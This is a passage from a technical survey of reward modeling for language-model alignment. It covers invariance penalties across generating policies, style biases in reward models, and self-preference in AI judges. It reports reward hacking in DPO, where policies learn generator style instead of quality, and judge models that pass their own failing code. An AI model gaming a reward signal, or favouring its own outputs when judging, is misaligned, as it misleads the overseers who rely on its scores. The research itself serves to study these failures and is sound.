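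Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset with responses from many models and labels from an AI judge. They generated new responses with one larger and one smaller model, and always labeled the larger model's response as better. DPO on the original data improved the benchmark averages of all six models they trained, by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points. When they trained on responses from Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters instead, three of the six got worse and the other three improved less than they had on the original data. Data from four other pairs of generators, tested on a subset of the six models, also did much worse on average than the original data.

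During training, reward accuracy, the share of training pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, differed by about 27 percent between the two kinds of data. It was higher for the single pairs, even though they produced worse models. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which the policy learns to tell the two generators apart instead of learning which response is better. Their reading assumes that the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses is about the same in both kinds of data. If the gap is wider in the single pairs, their labels would be easier to predict from quality.

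In a more direct test, the team trained a simple classifier on only 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, to separate chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83 percent for a pair of OLMo 2 models whose answers hardly differed in length. It was 100 percent for another pair, which the team picked to show how extreme the problem can be.

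Finally, they drew responses from nine generators and sorted the generators into three tiers by benchmark scores. They labeled the response from the higher tier as better, still without using a judge. The table gives the change in each trained model's benchmark average, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Single pairs (average) | Nine generators | Original data with AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
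| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Three of the four models gained from the larger pool, but none came close to the results with the original data. The nine-generator data and the single-pair data also came from different sets of models and were ranked differently, so diversity may not explain the whole gain. No experiment removed the style features themselves, which Curci and colleagues considered impractical on such a varied dataset.

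These results all concern DPO and the diversity of generators. Curci and colleagues did not test an invariance penalty or any separately trained reward model. Their results support the premise of the case for invariance, that training can teach a generator's style in place of quality, but they provide little evidence on whether a penalty would prevent this.

The results also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that size-based labels did as well as a judge. The conflict is sharpest for OLMo 2, a family of open models. Geng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version and got an average of 55.0 with size-based labels and 54.8 with the developers' own preference data. Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version and found a gain of 4.8 points from the judged data and a slight average loss from five single pairs. The two teams used different generators,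 and the Qwen 2.5 pair in the earlier work may have differed less in style, though neither team tested that explanation.

Safety training provides further evidence. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. In one condition, the chosen response came from GPT-4o and the rejected one from the model being trained. In another, both came from the model being trained, and a reward model picked the better and the worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompts designed to defeat safety training produced a harmful answer 56 percent of the time after training with GPT-4o's responses, 30 percent when a reward model chose from a pool of 11 models, and 16 percent with the model's own responses.

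A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's responses from the trained model's with almost no overlap, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Both results fit the shortcut explanation. But when Wang, Chen and colleagues took a similar dataset with human-chosen responses and evened out length, formatting or relevance, attack success barely fell or even rose, so the shortcut wasn't any of those three alone. A model's own responses also have the advantage of resembling what it will go on to write.

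Within-policy pairs can teach something useful. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained a model on pairs of answers to mathematics problems, all generated by one smaller model from the same family. Accuracy rose from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent, whichever of the two answers was correct, and even when both were wrong. The useful signal can't have been the generator's identity, and it wasn't mainly the correctness of the final answer either.

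### Reward models and the styles of particular models

The DPO experiments leave open whether separately trained reward models favour particular styles. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this in five of them, most near the top of a standard leaderboard. They used 4,800 responses from 24 language models and estimated how much each response resembled the writing of each of ten models. The measure is

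Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y|x) − median of s_k(y|x) over the other nine models k,

where s_m is the log-probability that model m assigns to the response, divided by the response's length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes the part that all the models share, so that a response doesn't count as typical of one model just because it is ordinary prose. The team then computed the rank correlation between this measure and the reward.

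The correlations were weak on average, with a mean absolute value of about 0.1 for each reward model, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5 7B's, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The three from Skywork gave lower scores to text that resembled Llama 2's, with correlations down to −0.21. Fein and colleagues estimate that similarity to a single model's style accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4 to 16 percent in the stronger cases.

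They think style is contaminating the reward, but the measurement doesn't control for quality. Llama 2 is an older model, and text that resembles its writing may be worse. However, an older reward model had positive correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 with the same Llama 2 styles that the Skywork models scored lower, so at least one of these reward models must be responding to something other than quality.

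The pattern is also not simply a preference for the styles of related models. Skywork's reward model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with the style of Qwen3 8B, compared with 0.17 for that of Llama 3.1 8B.

Removing the bias may be hard. Fein and colleagues could reduce several other biases, including a preference for confident wording, by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal features, but they consider sensitivity to model style too entangled with quality for that. Their evidence is mixed. Deleting one direction cut the AUROC of a style classifier from 66–85 percent to 53–62 percent, but it may also have removed information about quality.

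### A biased judge can be perfectly invariant

The running example assumes that the marker had no effect on the labelers. The case for invariance depends on this assumption, which can be false when an AI system supplies the labels, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared GPT-4's choices with people's on conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4's choices matched people's 94.5 percent of the time when people preferred GPT-4's response to another model's, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's response.

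Self-preference may come from familiarity rather than authorship. Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model, for the open models among their judges. Most of these judges favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and in most cases the preference was about as strong whether or not the judge had written the response. A model's own responses usually have low perplexity for that model, so this preference would be enough to make it appear to favour itself. The explanation remains untested for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because its perplexities were unavailable.

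Suppose such a judge labels the pairs in the two-policy example and values the marker at half a point, whichever policy wrote the response. A marked response then beats an equally good unmarked one 62 percent of the time, whether the pair comes from A, from B or from both. A reward model that gives the marker a weight of 0.5 predicts these labels as well as possible in every environment. It therefore satisfies the IRM condition, and requiring invariance does not remove the bias.

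The same holds for any bias of a judge that sees only the prompt and the two responses. A reward model that reproduces the judge's verdicts exactly, errors included, is invariant across policies. Even a judge that recognizes its own writing and deliberately favours it has a stable preference in this sense.

Such biases can be large even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether programs passed particular tests, then ran the tests to check the verdicts. Eight of the 12 were significantly more likely to pass failing code if it was their own than if it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, although its verdicts were 97 percent accurate overall. Style may not be the reason, since a model that misunderstood a problem when writing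 the code could misunderstand it again when judging.

Exposing a judge's bias would require labels from several judges, treating each judge rather than each policy as an environment. This could work only where the judges' biases differ, and there is some evidence that they do. Of the 20 models tested in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own responses, nine marked them down and three were close to neutral. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

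## Experiments with invariance across policies and response sources

The direct test of the proposal would be to train a language-model reward model with an IRM penalty across generating policies, run reinforcement learning against it, and see whether overoptimization starts later than usual. No one appears to have published such a study. It could use existing resources, since UltraFeedback records which model wrote each answer and the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues measures overoptimization. The nearest experiments use simulated robots instead of language models, impose a requirement other than IRM's, or define their environments by something other than which policy generated the response.

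### The IRM penalty on demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations of a task, without comparisons, by finding a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be close to optimal. The demonstrations often come from several experts, and researchers usually pool them. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) argues that a reward function trained on pooled demonstrations reflects the experts' individual habits as well as their shared goal. The paper instead treats each expert as an environment.

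In their model, every step has a label O, which is 1 if the step is one that an expert would take. For an action a in state s,

P(O = 1 | s, a) ∝ exp(r(s, a)).

They assume that experts differ because of interventions, meaning changes to the process that produces the behaviour, and that these interventions don't change the relation between a step and its optimality. Two experts may prefer different routes, but what counts as a good step is the same for both. They also assume that every expert performs the task nearly optimally.

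The penalty is the squared derivative from IRMv1, computed separately for each expert. Where the problem is small enough to solve exactly, it simplifies to

‖ E_e[φ(ξ)] − E_r[φ(ξ)] ‖².

Here ξ is a trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions), φ gives its learned features, E_e averages over expert e's demonstrations, and E_r averages over the trajectories that the current reward function predicts. E_r is the same for all experts acting in the same world, so the penalty can reach zero for all of them only if their average features are equal. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, their average rewards must then be equal too.

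On demonstrations, the IRM penalty becomes a weak form of the equal-score requirement because every demonstration has the same label, "optimal", whereas preference data also record which response lost. Requiring equal average rewards is reasonable when all the experts are nearly optimal, since that assumption rules out large gaps in quality. It would be wrong for policies A and B in the running example, whose true averages are 0.4 and 1.0.

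The first experiment uses a gridworld in which an agent travels from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of demonstrations follow different routes, in very unequal numbers: 40, 10 and 1 in the paper's text, but 400, 25 and 3 in a caption. Without the penalty, the learned reward stayed close to the demonstrated routes and partly failed to guide the agent. With the penalty, it reflected all the routes, more clearly at the higher of two penalty strengths. In a second grid, with five sets of 50 demonstrations that all headed the same way, the penalized reward rose toward the goal and the others did not. In both cases the evidence is a map of the reward, which readers judge by eye.

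In the second experiment, Ovinnikov and colleagues took ten demonstrations for each of five simulated robots from pretrained policies, and added random noise to the actions with a probability of 30 percent at each step. The variety among the "experts" therefore comes mainly from noise. They learned a reward with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which one network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the demonstrations from the behaviour of a policy trained to imitate them. They then froze the reward and trained a new policy from scratch in a simulator with altered physics. The table shows the true reward after they changed the robots' body mass.

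| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | IRM penalty | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

Training with the IRM penalty beat training without a penalty on all five robots, and did so again with two other adversarial algorithms. But the smoothness penalty, which only limits how fast the discriminator's output can change with its input and doesn't use the demonstrators' identities, brought most of the same gain on Walker and HalfCheetah and a slightly larger gain on Hopper. Only on Humanoid is the gap between the two penalties larger than the spread across runs. The team tried four strengths of the IRM penalty but only two of the smoothness penalty and reported the best for each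 robot, which gives IRM an advantage.

Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the discriminator less overconfident, whatever the environments are. Assigning the demonstrations to environments at random would have been a useful control. Still, the design shares an important feature with RLHF, since the frozen reward has to guide a policy that did not exist when the reward was learned.

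An earlier paper, *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023), comes closer to treating policies as environments. Ovinnikov and Buhmann apply the same penalty to a discriminator and note that some algorithms learn from a replay buffer, a store of behaviour from many past versions of the policy. They count those versions as different settings but do not label which version produced which behaviour, arguing that IRMv1 needs no explicit labels. This loses most of the benefit of IRM, because pooling the behaviour hides the differences between versions.

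With a replay buffer, the penalty raised the average true reward in all eight comparisons on simulated robots. For Ant, the average rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the demonstrators' 4,304. The penalty also raised the average true reward in all eight comparisons that used an algorithm that keeps no old behaviour, so past policies in the data can't fully explain the gains, although the largest gains for Ant came with the buffer.

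Results from a simpler navigation task are weaker than the "consistent positive effect" the paper describes. Across two algorithms, four penalty strengths and four training schedules, the penalized version beat the unpenalized one in 16 of 32 cases. The best of the four strengths won in seven of the eight combinations of algorithm and schedule, but chance alone would produce between six and seven wins on average. In the later paper, Ovinnikov and colleagues found no significant effect during adversarial training and saw the benefit only when they reused the frozen reward.

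### Matching old responses to the current policy's

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train reward models for language models with their method, DIAL. It takes labeled comparisons from one source and unlabeled responses from another, and trains the reward model so that its internal features have the same distribution for both. In their reinforcement learning experiment, the labeled source is the original preference data and the unlabeled source is the current policy's responses.

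DIAL adds two small output networks to a language model. One produces the reward and learns from the labeled pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other, the critic, gives each response a number d(x, y) and learns to make the following difference as large as possible:

E_old[d(x, y)] − E_new[d(x, y)].

A penalty stops the critic d from changing too steeply between nearby features. Under that limit, the largest possible difference between the critic's average outputs on the two sets of features equals the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the least average distance that points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Training alternates between updating the critic to increase this difference and freezing the critic while adjusting the language model to shrink it. Ideally, no critic can then distinguish old responses from new ones by their features.

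In each batch, half of the old responses are chosen and half are rejected. Exact matching would therefore give the policy's responses the same features as a set in which half the responses were rejected, no matter how good the policy had become.

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound. Let ε be the average of σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)), the probability that the reward model gives to the wrong answer, and let K be the most that the reward can change per unit of distance between responses. Then

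ε_new ≤ ε_old + (K/2) · W₁(old, new),

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. The proof begins with one comparison. If the responses move slightly, each score changes by at most K times the distance, and the logistic function, whose slope never exceeds ¼, shrinks the effect on the error. Next, the proof averages over possible opponents, so that each response has a single expected error h(x, y). The difference between the averages of h over old and new responses then cannot exceed the steepness of h times the Wasserstein distance.

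This argument assumes more than the theorem states. It treats the same response as the better one after both texts change, but a small change, such as one wrong digit, can reverse which is better. Suppose the reward model correctly scores one old response 2 points above another, which gives an error of 0.12. A new policy then writes a close variant of each, differing from its original by a hundredth of the distance between the two originals. The bound allows an error of about 0.13 on the new pair, but the error would be about 0.88 if the small changes reversed the true preference.

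The expected error h also depends on the opponents. In the two-policy example, with the correct reward model, a good response has an expected error of 0.20 against A's responses and 0.31 against B's. The proof uses the same h for both sources.

The theorem and the training method also use different distances. DIAL reduces the distance between features, but the theorem measures the distance between the responses themselves, which no training of the reward model can change. A version of the bound for features would have to assume that the features preserve every difference that matters to labelers, and adversarial matching can erase such differences.

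Wu and Choudhury describe how feature alignment can fail. Suppose the labeled task is to pick out the vegetable from a list of fruits, and the unlabeled task is to pick out the fruit from a list of vegetables. The network could align the features of fruits and vegetables and still learn the rule "not fruit", which is always right in the first task and always wrong in the second. The equivalent mistake for policies would be to align a new policy's bad responses with an old policy's good ones. Wu and Choudhury suggest more varied unlabeled data as a remedy.

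In practice, DIAL often removed a shortcut anyway. In one experiment, reward models were trained to prefer the odd one out in lists of five foods, four from one category and one from another. When the labeled lists all had the same main category, such as desserts, an ordinary reward model could succeed by learning "not a dessert". On lists with other main categories, the ordinary model averaged 32 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 20 percent. DIAL averaged 56 percent and did better in all 20 combinations of categories.

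DIAL's other tests involve changes of domain. DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 66.1 percent when the reward model had to transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1 to 70.3 percent when it had to transfer from formal to informal writing. Matching is safest when good and bad answers are about as common in one domain as in the other. That should be true here, because the researchers made one domain in each test by translating or rewriting Reddit posts from the same collection.

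When the domains differed more, the improvement was small relative to what was possible. For a reward model trained on fragments of student essays and tested on whole essays, the rank correlation with human grades rose from 0.508 to 0.556, while a reward model trained on graded whole essays reached 0.855.

The reinforcement learning experiment used XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but that a model should answer, such as how to kill a Python process, and questions it should refuse. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, trained on 227 prompts for 20 epochs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response complied or refused, and the true reward was the share of responses that did so correctly. After each epoch, the researchers drew one response per prompt from the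 updated policy and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to those responses. The comparison run kept the original reward model throughout.

Over three runs of each kind, the true reward rose faster with DIAL and was higher on held-out prompts, though Wu and Choudhury report this only as curves. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because DIAL also trains the reward model further on the old preference pairs between epochs and the comparison run doesn't. A third kind of run, with the extra training but no critic, would have isolated it. Wu and Choudhury also halved the learning rates every five epochs in the DIAL runs, though they say the same schedule did not help the comparison run.

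XSTest is also a narrow test, because its true reward depends only on whether the response complies with the prompt. It provides little evidence about longer answers that can be good or bad in many ways. DIAL also has access to the current policy's responses before scoring more of them. In this respect it is closer to refitting the reward model than to IRM, which would have to rely on differences among past policies.

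### Equal returns across groups of responses

Reinforcement learning can impose a kind of invariance on the policy and leave the reward model alone. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, describe their work as the first attempt to bring group invariance into reinforcement learning. A classifier sorts responses into two groups so that the average return, meaning total reward, differs between them as much as possible. The policy is then trained to maximize

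average return − β · Var(average return in each group).

This resembles the equal-loss penalty but uses return instead of loss. Two groups emerged, an easy one where reward rose fast and fluctuated, and a hard one where it rose slowly. The method also relaxes the KL penalty on responses that the classifier does not place in the high-return group.

The team trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data and OpenAI's summarization data. GPT-4 then compared their model's responses with those of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. On prompts from the harmlessness data, their model won 40 percent of comparisons and lost 26 percent. Without the variance term, it won 31 percent and lost 30 percent. On summaries, it won 34 percent and lost 18 percent with the term, and won 29 percent and lost 24 percent without it. Human judges gave similar results for the full method.

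These results show real improvements in a language model after reinforcement learning, and the comparison isolates the effect of the invariance term better than DIAL's does. But the groups differ in how hard it is to earn reward, not in the source of the training responses. The reward model is also unchanged, so if it favours some policy's stock phrase, a policy can use that phrase in both groups and keep their returns equal.

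### Removing the influence of particular features

Wang and colleagues used PPO to test their penalty on differences between score distributions, and they ran the test for several features. One of these, an added phrase, closely resembles the style marker in the two-policy example. Each prompt contained a question and the user's hesitant but correct guess. The team added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80 percent of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20 percent. A policy trained with reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model included the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7 percent of test prompts. The penalty reduced that share to 62.6 percent, and a version that matches the score distributions separately for chosen and rejected responses reduced it to 19.8 percent.

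A response with the phrase was the chosen one 80 percent of the time, so the first version also pulls the scores of correct and incorrect answers together. This is probably why the second version did better. In this experiment every chosen response is equally good by design, which isn't true of the preferred responses of policies A and B.

Even with a well-chosen feature, the effect on accuracy is hard to predict. In another test, the model classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data in which every positive review mentioned a certain concept, such as food or acting. On restaurant reviews that mentioned the concept, the second version raised average accuracy from 70 to 99 percent. On film reviews it lowered accuracy from 74 to 58 percent, while the first version raised it to 88 percent. Wang and colleagues do not explain this trade-off.

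They also tried response length and references to demographic groups as features. They never used the policy that wrote the response, although the penalty would accept policies as its bins. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, object that the method requires someone to name the unwanted feature in advance. Using the policy as the feature would partly answer that objection because it would be a proxy for many stylistic traits at once, but it would also be a proxy for quality.

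Yang and colleagues split the reward model's internal representation into two parts and compute the reward from only one, without specifying which features the reward should ignore. A second network is trained to predict preferences from the other part, while the reward model is trained to remove whatever information makes those predictions succeed. Because the method doesn't divide the data into environments, it can't distinguish a marker that predicts preference across the whole dataset from a real sign of quality. The losses push such a marker into the part that determines the reward, and only a general limit on how much information that part can hold counteracts this.

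Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce another method, Crome, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They divide an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, which determine its true reward, and spurious ones, such as length. Crome is based on the assumption that the relation between the question, the causal attributes and the reward would stay the same with "a different labeler or answer generator", while correlations that involve spurious attributes might change. The assumption about answer generators is the idea behind the same-optimal-predictor requirement. The assumption about labelers is stronger, and the different biases of AI judges are evidence against it.

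Crome doesn't enforce the assumption by comparing generators. Instead, a language model lists the causal attributes for a question and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also learns from ties, as in *Selective Tie Learning*, but the team creates them by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the reward model should score them equally, whatever their style. The loss on a tie is

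−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores.

Ties of this kind could make a reward model rely less on a policy's style marker without anyone having to identify the marker. In the two-policy example, a reward model that detects only the marker gives it a weight of 0.45 on cross-policy pairs. If each of those pairs also appeared once as a tie under an unrelated question, the best weight would fall to about 0.22. However, a neural network can learn to ignore the marker when an answer is off-topic and still use it when the answer is relevant.

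The team trained Crome on UltraFeedback, which labels each response with the generator that wrote it. They could have used these labels to check whether the relation between attributes and reward is stable across the 17 generators, but did not. On RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses, Crome raised accuracy from 79.1 to 85.5 percent with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and the Bradley-Terry loss. An earlier augmentation method reached 83.5 percent but did better than Crome on the subset of difficult chat questions.

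Srivastava and colleagues optimized against the reward model only through best-of-n sampling. With n = 4, GPT-4 preferred the response Crome selected 28 percent of the time and the one an ordinary reward model selected 14 percent of the time, and it judged the rest ties. With n = 32, the figures were 45 and 22 percent. The team presents Crome's growing share of wins as a sign of robustness to rare spurious features, which become more likely to appear as n grows. But losses grew in proportion, so the ratio of wins to losses stayed at about two to one throughout. Best-of-32 sampling is also mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 2.5 from the original policy, so these results don't show how robust Crome would be under reinforcement learning.

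## The case against: policies differ in quality, and the reward should show it

Reinforcement learning is supposed to produce a policy that writes better responses than those in the preference data. When it succeeds, a correct reward model must give the new policy a higher average score than the policies that generated the data. A reward model whose scores had the same distribution for every policy could not do this, and reinforcement learning would have nothing to maximize because every policy would get the same average score.

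The conflict arises even between policies with the same style. In the running example, drawing four responses from policy A and keeping the best one raises the share of good responses from 20 to 59 percent, while the stock phrase stays as rare as before. This best-of-4 sampler is itself a policy, and the OpenAI summarization data include several such samplers. If the sampler picks with the reward model being trained, and that model must give A and the sampler equal score distributions, then it must give all of A's responses to a given prompt the same score. Otherwise, the highest of four scores would be distributed differently from a single score.

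### The error that equal scores force

The cost can be put in numbers. Call a response good if its score passes some threshold. With equal score distributions, the same share q of A's and B's responses passes. But 20 percent of A's responses are really good and 50 percent of B's. If the model calls 35 percent of A's responses good, at least 15 percent must be mistakes, because only 20 percent deserve it. In general,

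error on A ≥ |q − 0.2| and error on B ≥ |q − 0.5|.

Whatever q is, the two error rates sum to at least 0.3. The correct reward model, with its threshold halfway between 0 and 2, makes no errors.

This is a case of a theorem that *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves for decisions about groups of people. If a classifier gives two groups positive verdicts at the same rate, its error rates on them sum to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of positives. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half that difference, here 15 percent. The proof makes no other assumption about the classifier, so a larger network or more data would not lower this bound.

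A reward model can reach the minimum, but doing so is harmful. With q at 0.2, a model could classify A's responses perfectly and make all its errors on B's, labeling three in five of B's good responses as bad. Reinforcement learning should make those responses more common.

A more general bound comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. It concerns a model's internal features and also covers features that match only partly:

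error on A + error on B ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)², provided that d_labels ≥ d_features.

Both distances are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first compares how often good responses occur in A and B, and the second compares the features. For rates of 20 and 50 percent, d_labels is about 0.27, so perfectly matched features give a bound of 0.037, which is far looser than 0.3. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. The bound of 0.3 also holds for perfectly matched features, since any verdict computed from them is equally common for both policies. It therefore applies to DIAL's goal, where no critic can distinguish old responses from new ones.

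Matching can also fail when the policies are equal in quality. Zhao and colleagues give an example with one dataset spread evenly between −1 and 0 and another between 1 and 2. Half the points in each are positive, and a simple rule classifies both datasets perfectly. Shifting both onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes them match exactly. But every point is then positive in one dataset and negative in the other, so any classifier's error rates on the two datasets sum to 1. The same failure occurs in Wu and Choudhury's example of fruits and vegetables.

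Their experiments suggest that the harm grows with training. They matched features between a labeled and an unlabeled collection of digit images that contained the ten digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the unlabeled collection rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the labeled collection kept rising.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ, and proposes matching features separately within each label. For policies, that would mean matching features across policies separately for good and bad responses. The correct reward model would meet this requirement, but preference data record only which response won, not whether either response was good.

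### When quality is only partly visible

These bounds don't apply to the IRM condition, because the correct reward model satisfies it. But real reward models judge quality imperfectly, so the style marker helps them by indicating which policy wrote the response. For the earlier model, which misjudges the quality of one response in five, a response it rates as good is actually good 50 percent of the time if A wrote it and 80 percent of the time if B did. The table shows how often a reward model correctly predicts the labeler's choice on cross-policy pairs.

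| What the reward model detects besides the marker | Using the marker | Ignoring the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 50% |
| Quality, with one response in five misjudged | 64% | 61% |
| Quality, without error | 69% | 69% |

IRM removes the marker and therefore loses the difference between the last two columns, most of all where the reward model is weakest.

IRM has a second problem when the reward model measures quality imperfectly. When one response in a within-policy pair appears good and the other appears bad, the one that appears good wins 67 percent of the time for A and 73 percent for B, because apparent quality is more reliable for B. No single positive weight on apparent quality is best in both environments, so the strict IRM condition would remove this model's only evidence of quality too.

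The practical penalty has a milder effect. At λ = 200, which nearly eliminated the style marker in a model that detected nothing else, the weight on apparent quality falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. Above roughly λ = 325, however, the objective is lowest when the weight is zero. So in this example, a penalty strong enough to remove the style marker is only somewhat weaker than one that also removes quality.

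Real reward models also seem to rely on partly informative features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that they typically use several correlated spurious features, each carrying some signal about quality. One is agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues tried to delete the direction that tracks agreement in a reward model's internal features, but they could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without reducing agreement with their right answers or causing other losses.

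Efforts to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can overcorrect. Developers trained several recent reward models on data curated for this purpose. Fein and colleagues found that, on school mathematics problems, some of these models penalize length so heavily that they prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

A good reply to the argument from lost information is that the marker is evidence of quality only while policies keep writing as they did when the data were collected. Suppose reinforcement learning trains A to use the stock phrase in every response, with no change in quality. A reward model that detects only the marker gives this new policy an average score of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for B and 0.05 for the original A. The new policy's true average is still 0.4, while B's is 1.0. On pairs comparing the new policy with B, the model's accuracy is 49 percent,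 so the nine-point advantage of using the marker is gone.

Reinforcement learning compares responses from the current policy, and the marker never improved accuracy on within-policy pairs. The spread of scores among the current policy's responses also matters, since it affects how fast the policy learns. The information that IRM discards is worth keeping in a reward model that ranks existing policies, for a leaderboard or to select training data, but it is much less useful in one that trains new policies.

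### Earned and unearned differences

A more discriminating approach would remove only the part of a policy's advantage that its responses don't deserve. Research on AI judges that favour their own answers faces the same task. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's bias into two parts:

average vote for itself − true win rate = (1 − a) · u − a · (1 − v).

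Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, v is the average probability it gives its own answer in those cases, and u is that probability when its own answer is worse. The first term is unearned credit and the second is unrecognized merit. The same identity holds for a reward model comparing two policies. A bias can go unnoticed when the two terms cancel. This happens with a at 0.5, u at 0.3 and v at 0.7, although the judge gives the worse answer an average probability of 0.3.

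Much of the apparent favouritism that models show towards their own answers is deserved. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven others, on questions with checkable answers. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, when the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97 percent of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86 percent of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was seldom the wrong one.

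Even the 86 percent may not be favouritism, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may accept a wrong answer from any model. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much less often the judge voted for the replacement. When they applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, about half the results lost statistical significance. The measured bias fell from 43.5 to 22.9 percent for Gemma 2 9B on open-ended questions, and from 33.5 percent to slightly below zero for Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension. A reward model's preference for one policy should be checked in the same way, against equally good responses from other policies.

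### CHARM: correcting an overvalued policy

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea directly to reward models, using human votes as the standard for how highly a policy should score. They used five open reward models to score 24 policies' answers to the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a common test set. They then compared each policy's average score with its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena.

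Scores and ratings were strongly correlated for all five reward models, as they should be if the policies differ in quality. But some policies scored far higher than expected from their ratings. The clearest case was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model tuned with SimPO, a method that trains on preference pairs. Its rating was 1216, below GPT-4o mini's 1272, but it sometimes outscored much stronger models.

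The overvalued policies had all been through preference tuning. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models that had AlpacaEval answers, preference-tuned models of around 7 billion parameters were prominent among the top 60, though many had no arena rating to compare with. Overoptimization would produce this pattern if the policies and the reward models had learned from similar preferences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shared training methods or datasets are the cause, but they did not test this.

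Their correction starts from the win rate that the ratings imply. For an overvalued policy O and a reference policy R, it is

P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)),

which gives the SimPO model about 42 percent against GPT-4o mini. The reward model implies a win rate of its own, the average of σ(s_O − s_R) over many prompts, where s_O and s_R are the scores of the two answers. For a reward model from Skywork, the reported mismatch works out to a win rate of about 79 percent. The team then finds the constant Δ that, added to every score of the overvalued policy, brings the average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) to 42 percent.

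Requiring equal scores would have meant aiming for a 50 percent win rate. CHARM instead leaves GPT-4o mini ahead by the same margin as human voters did, and removes only the part of the difference that was unwarranted.

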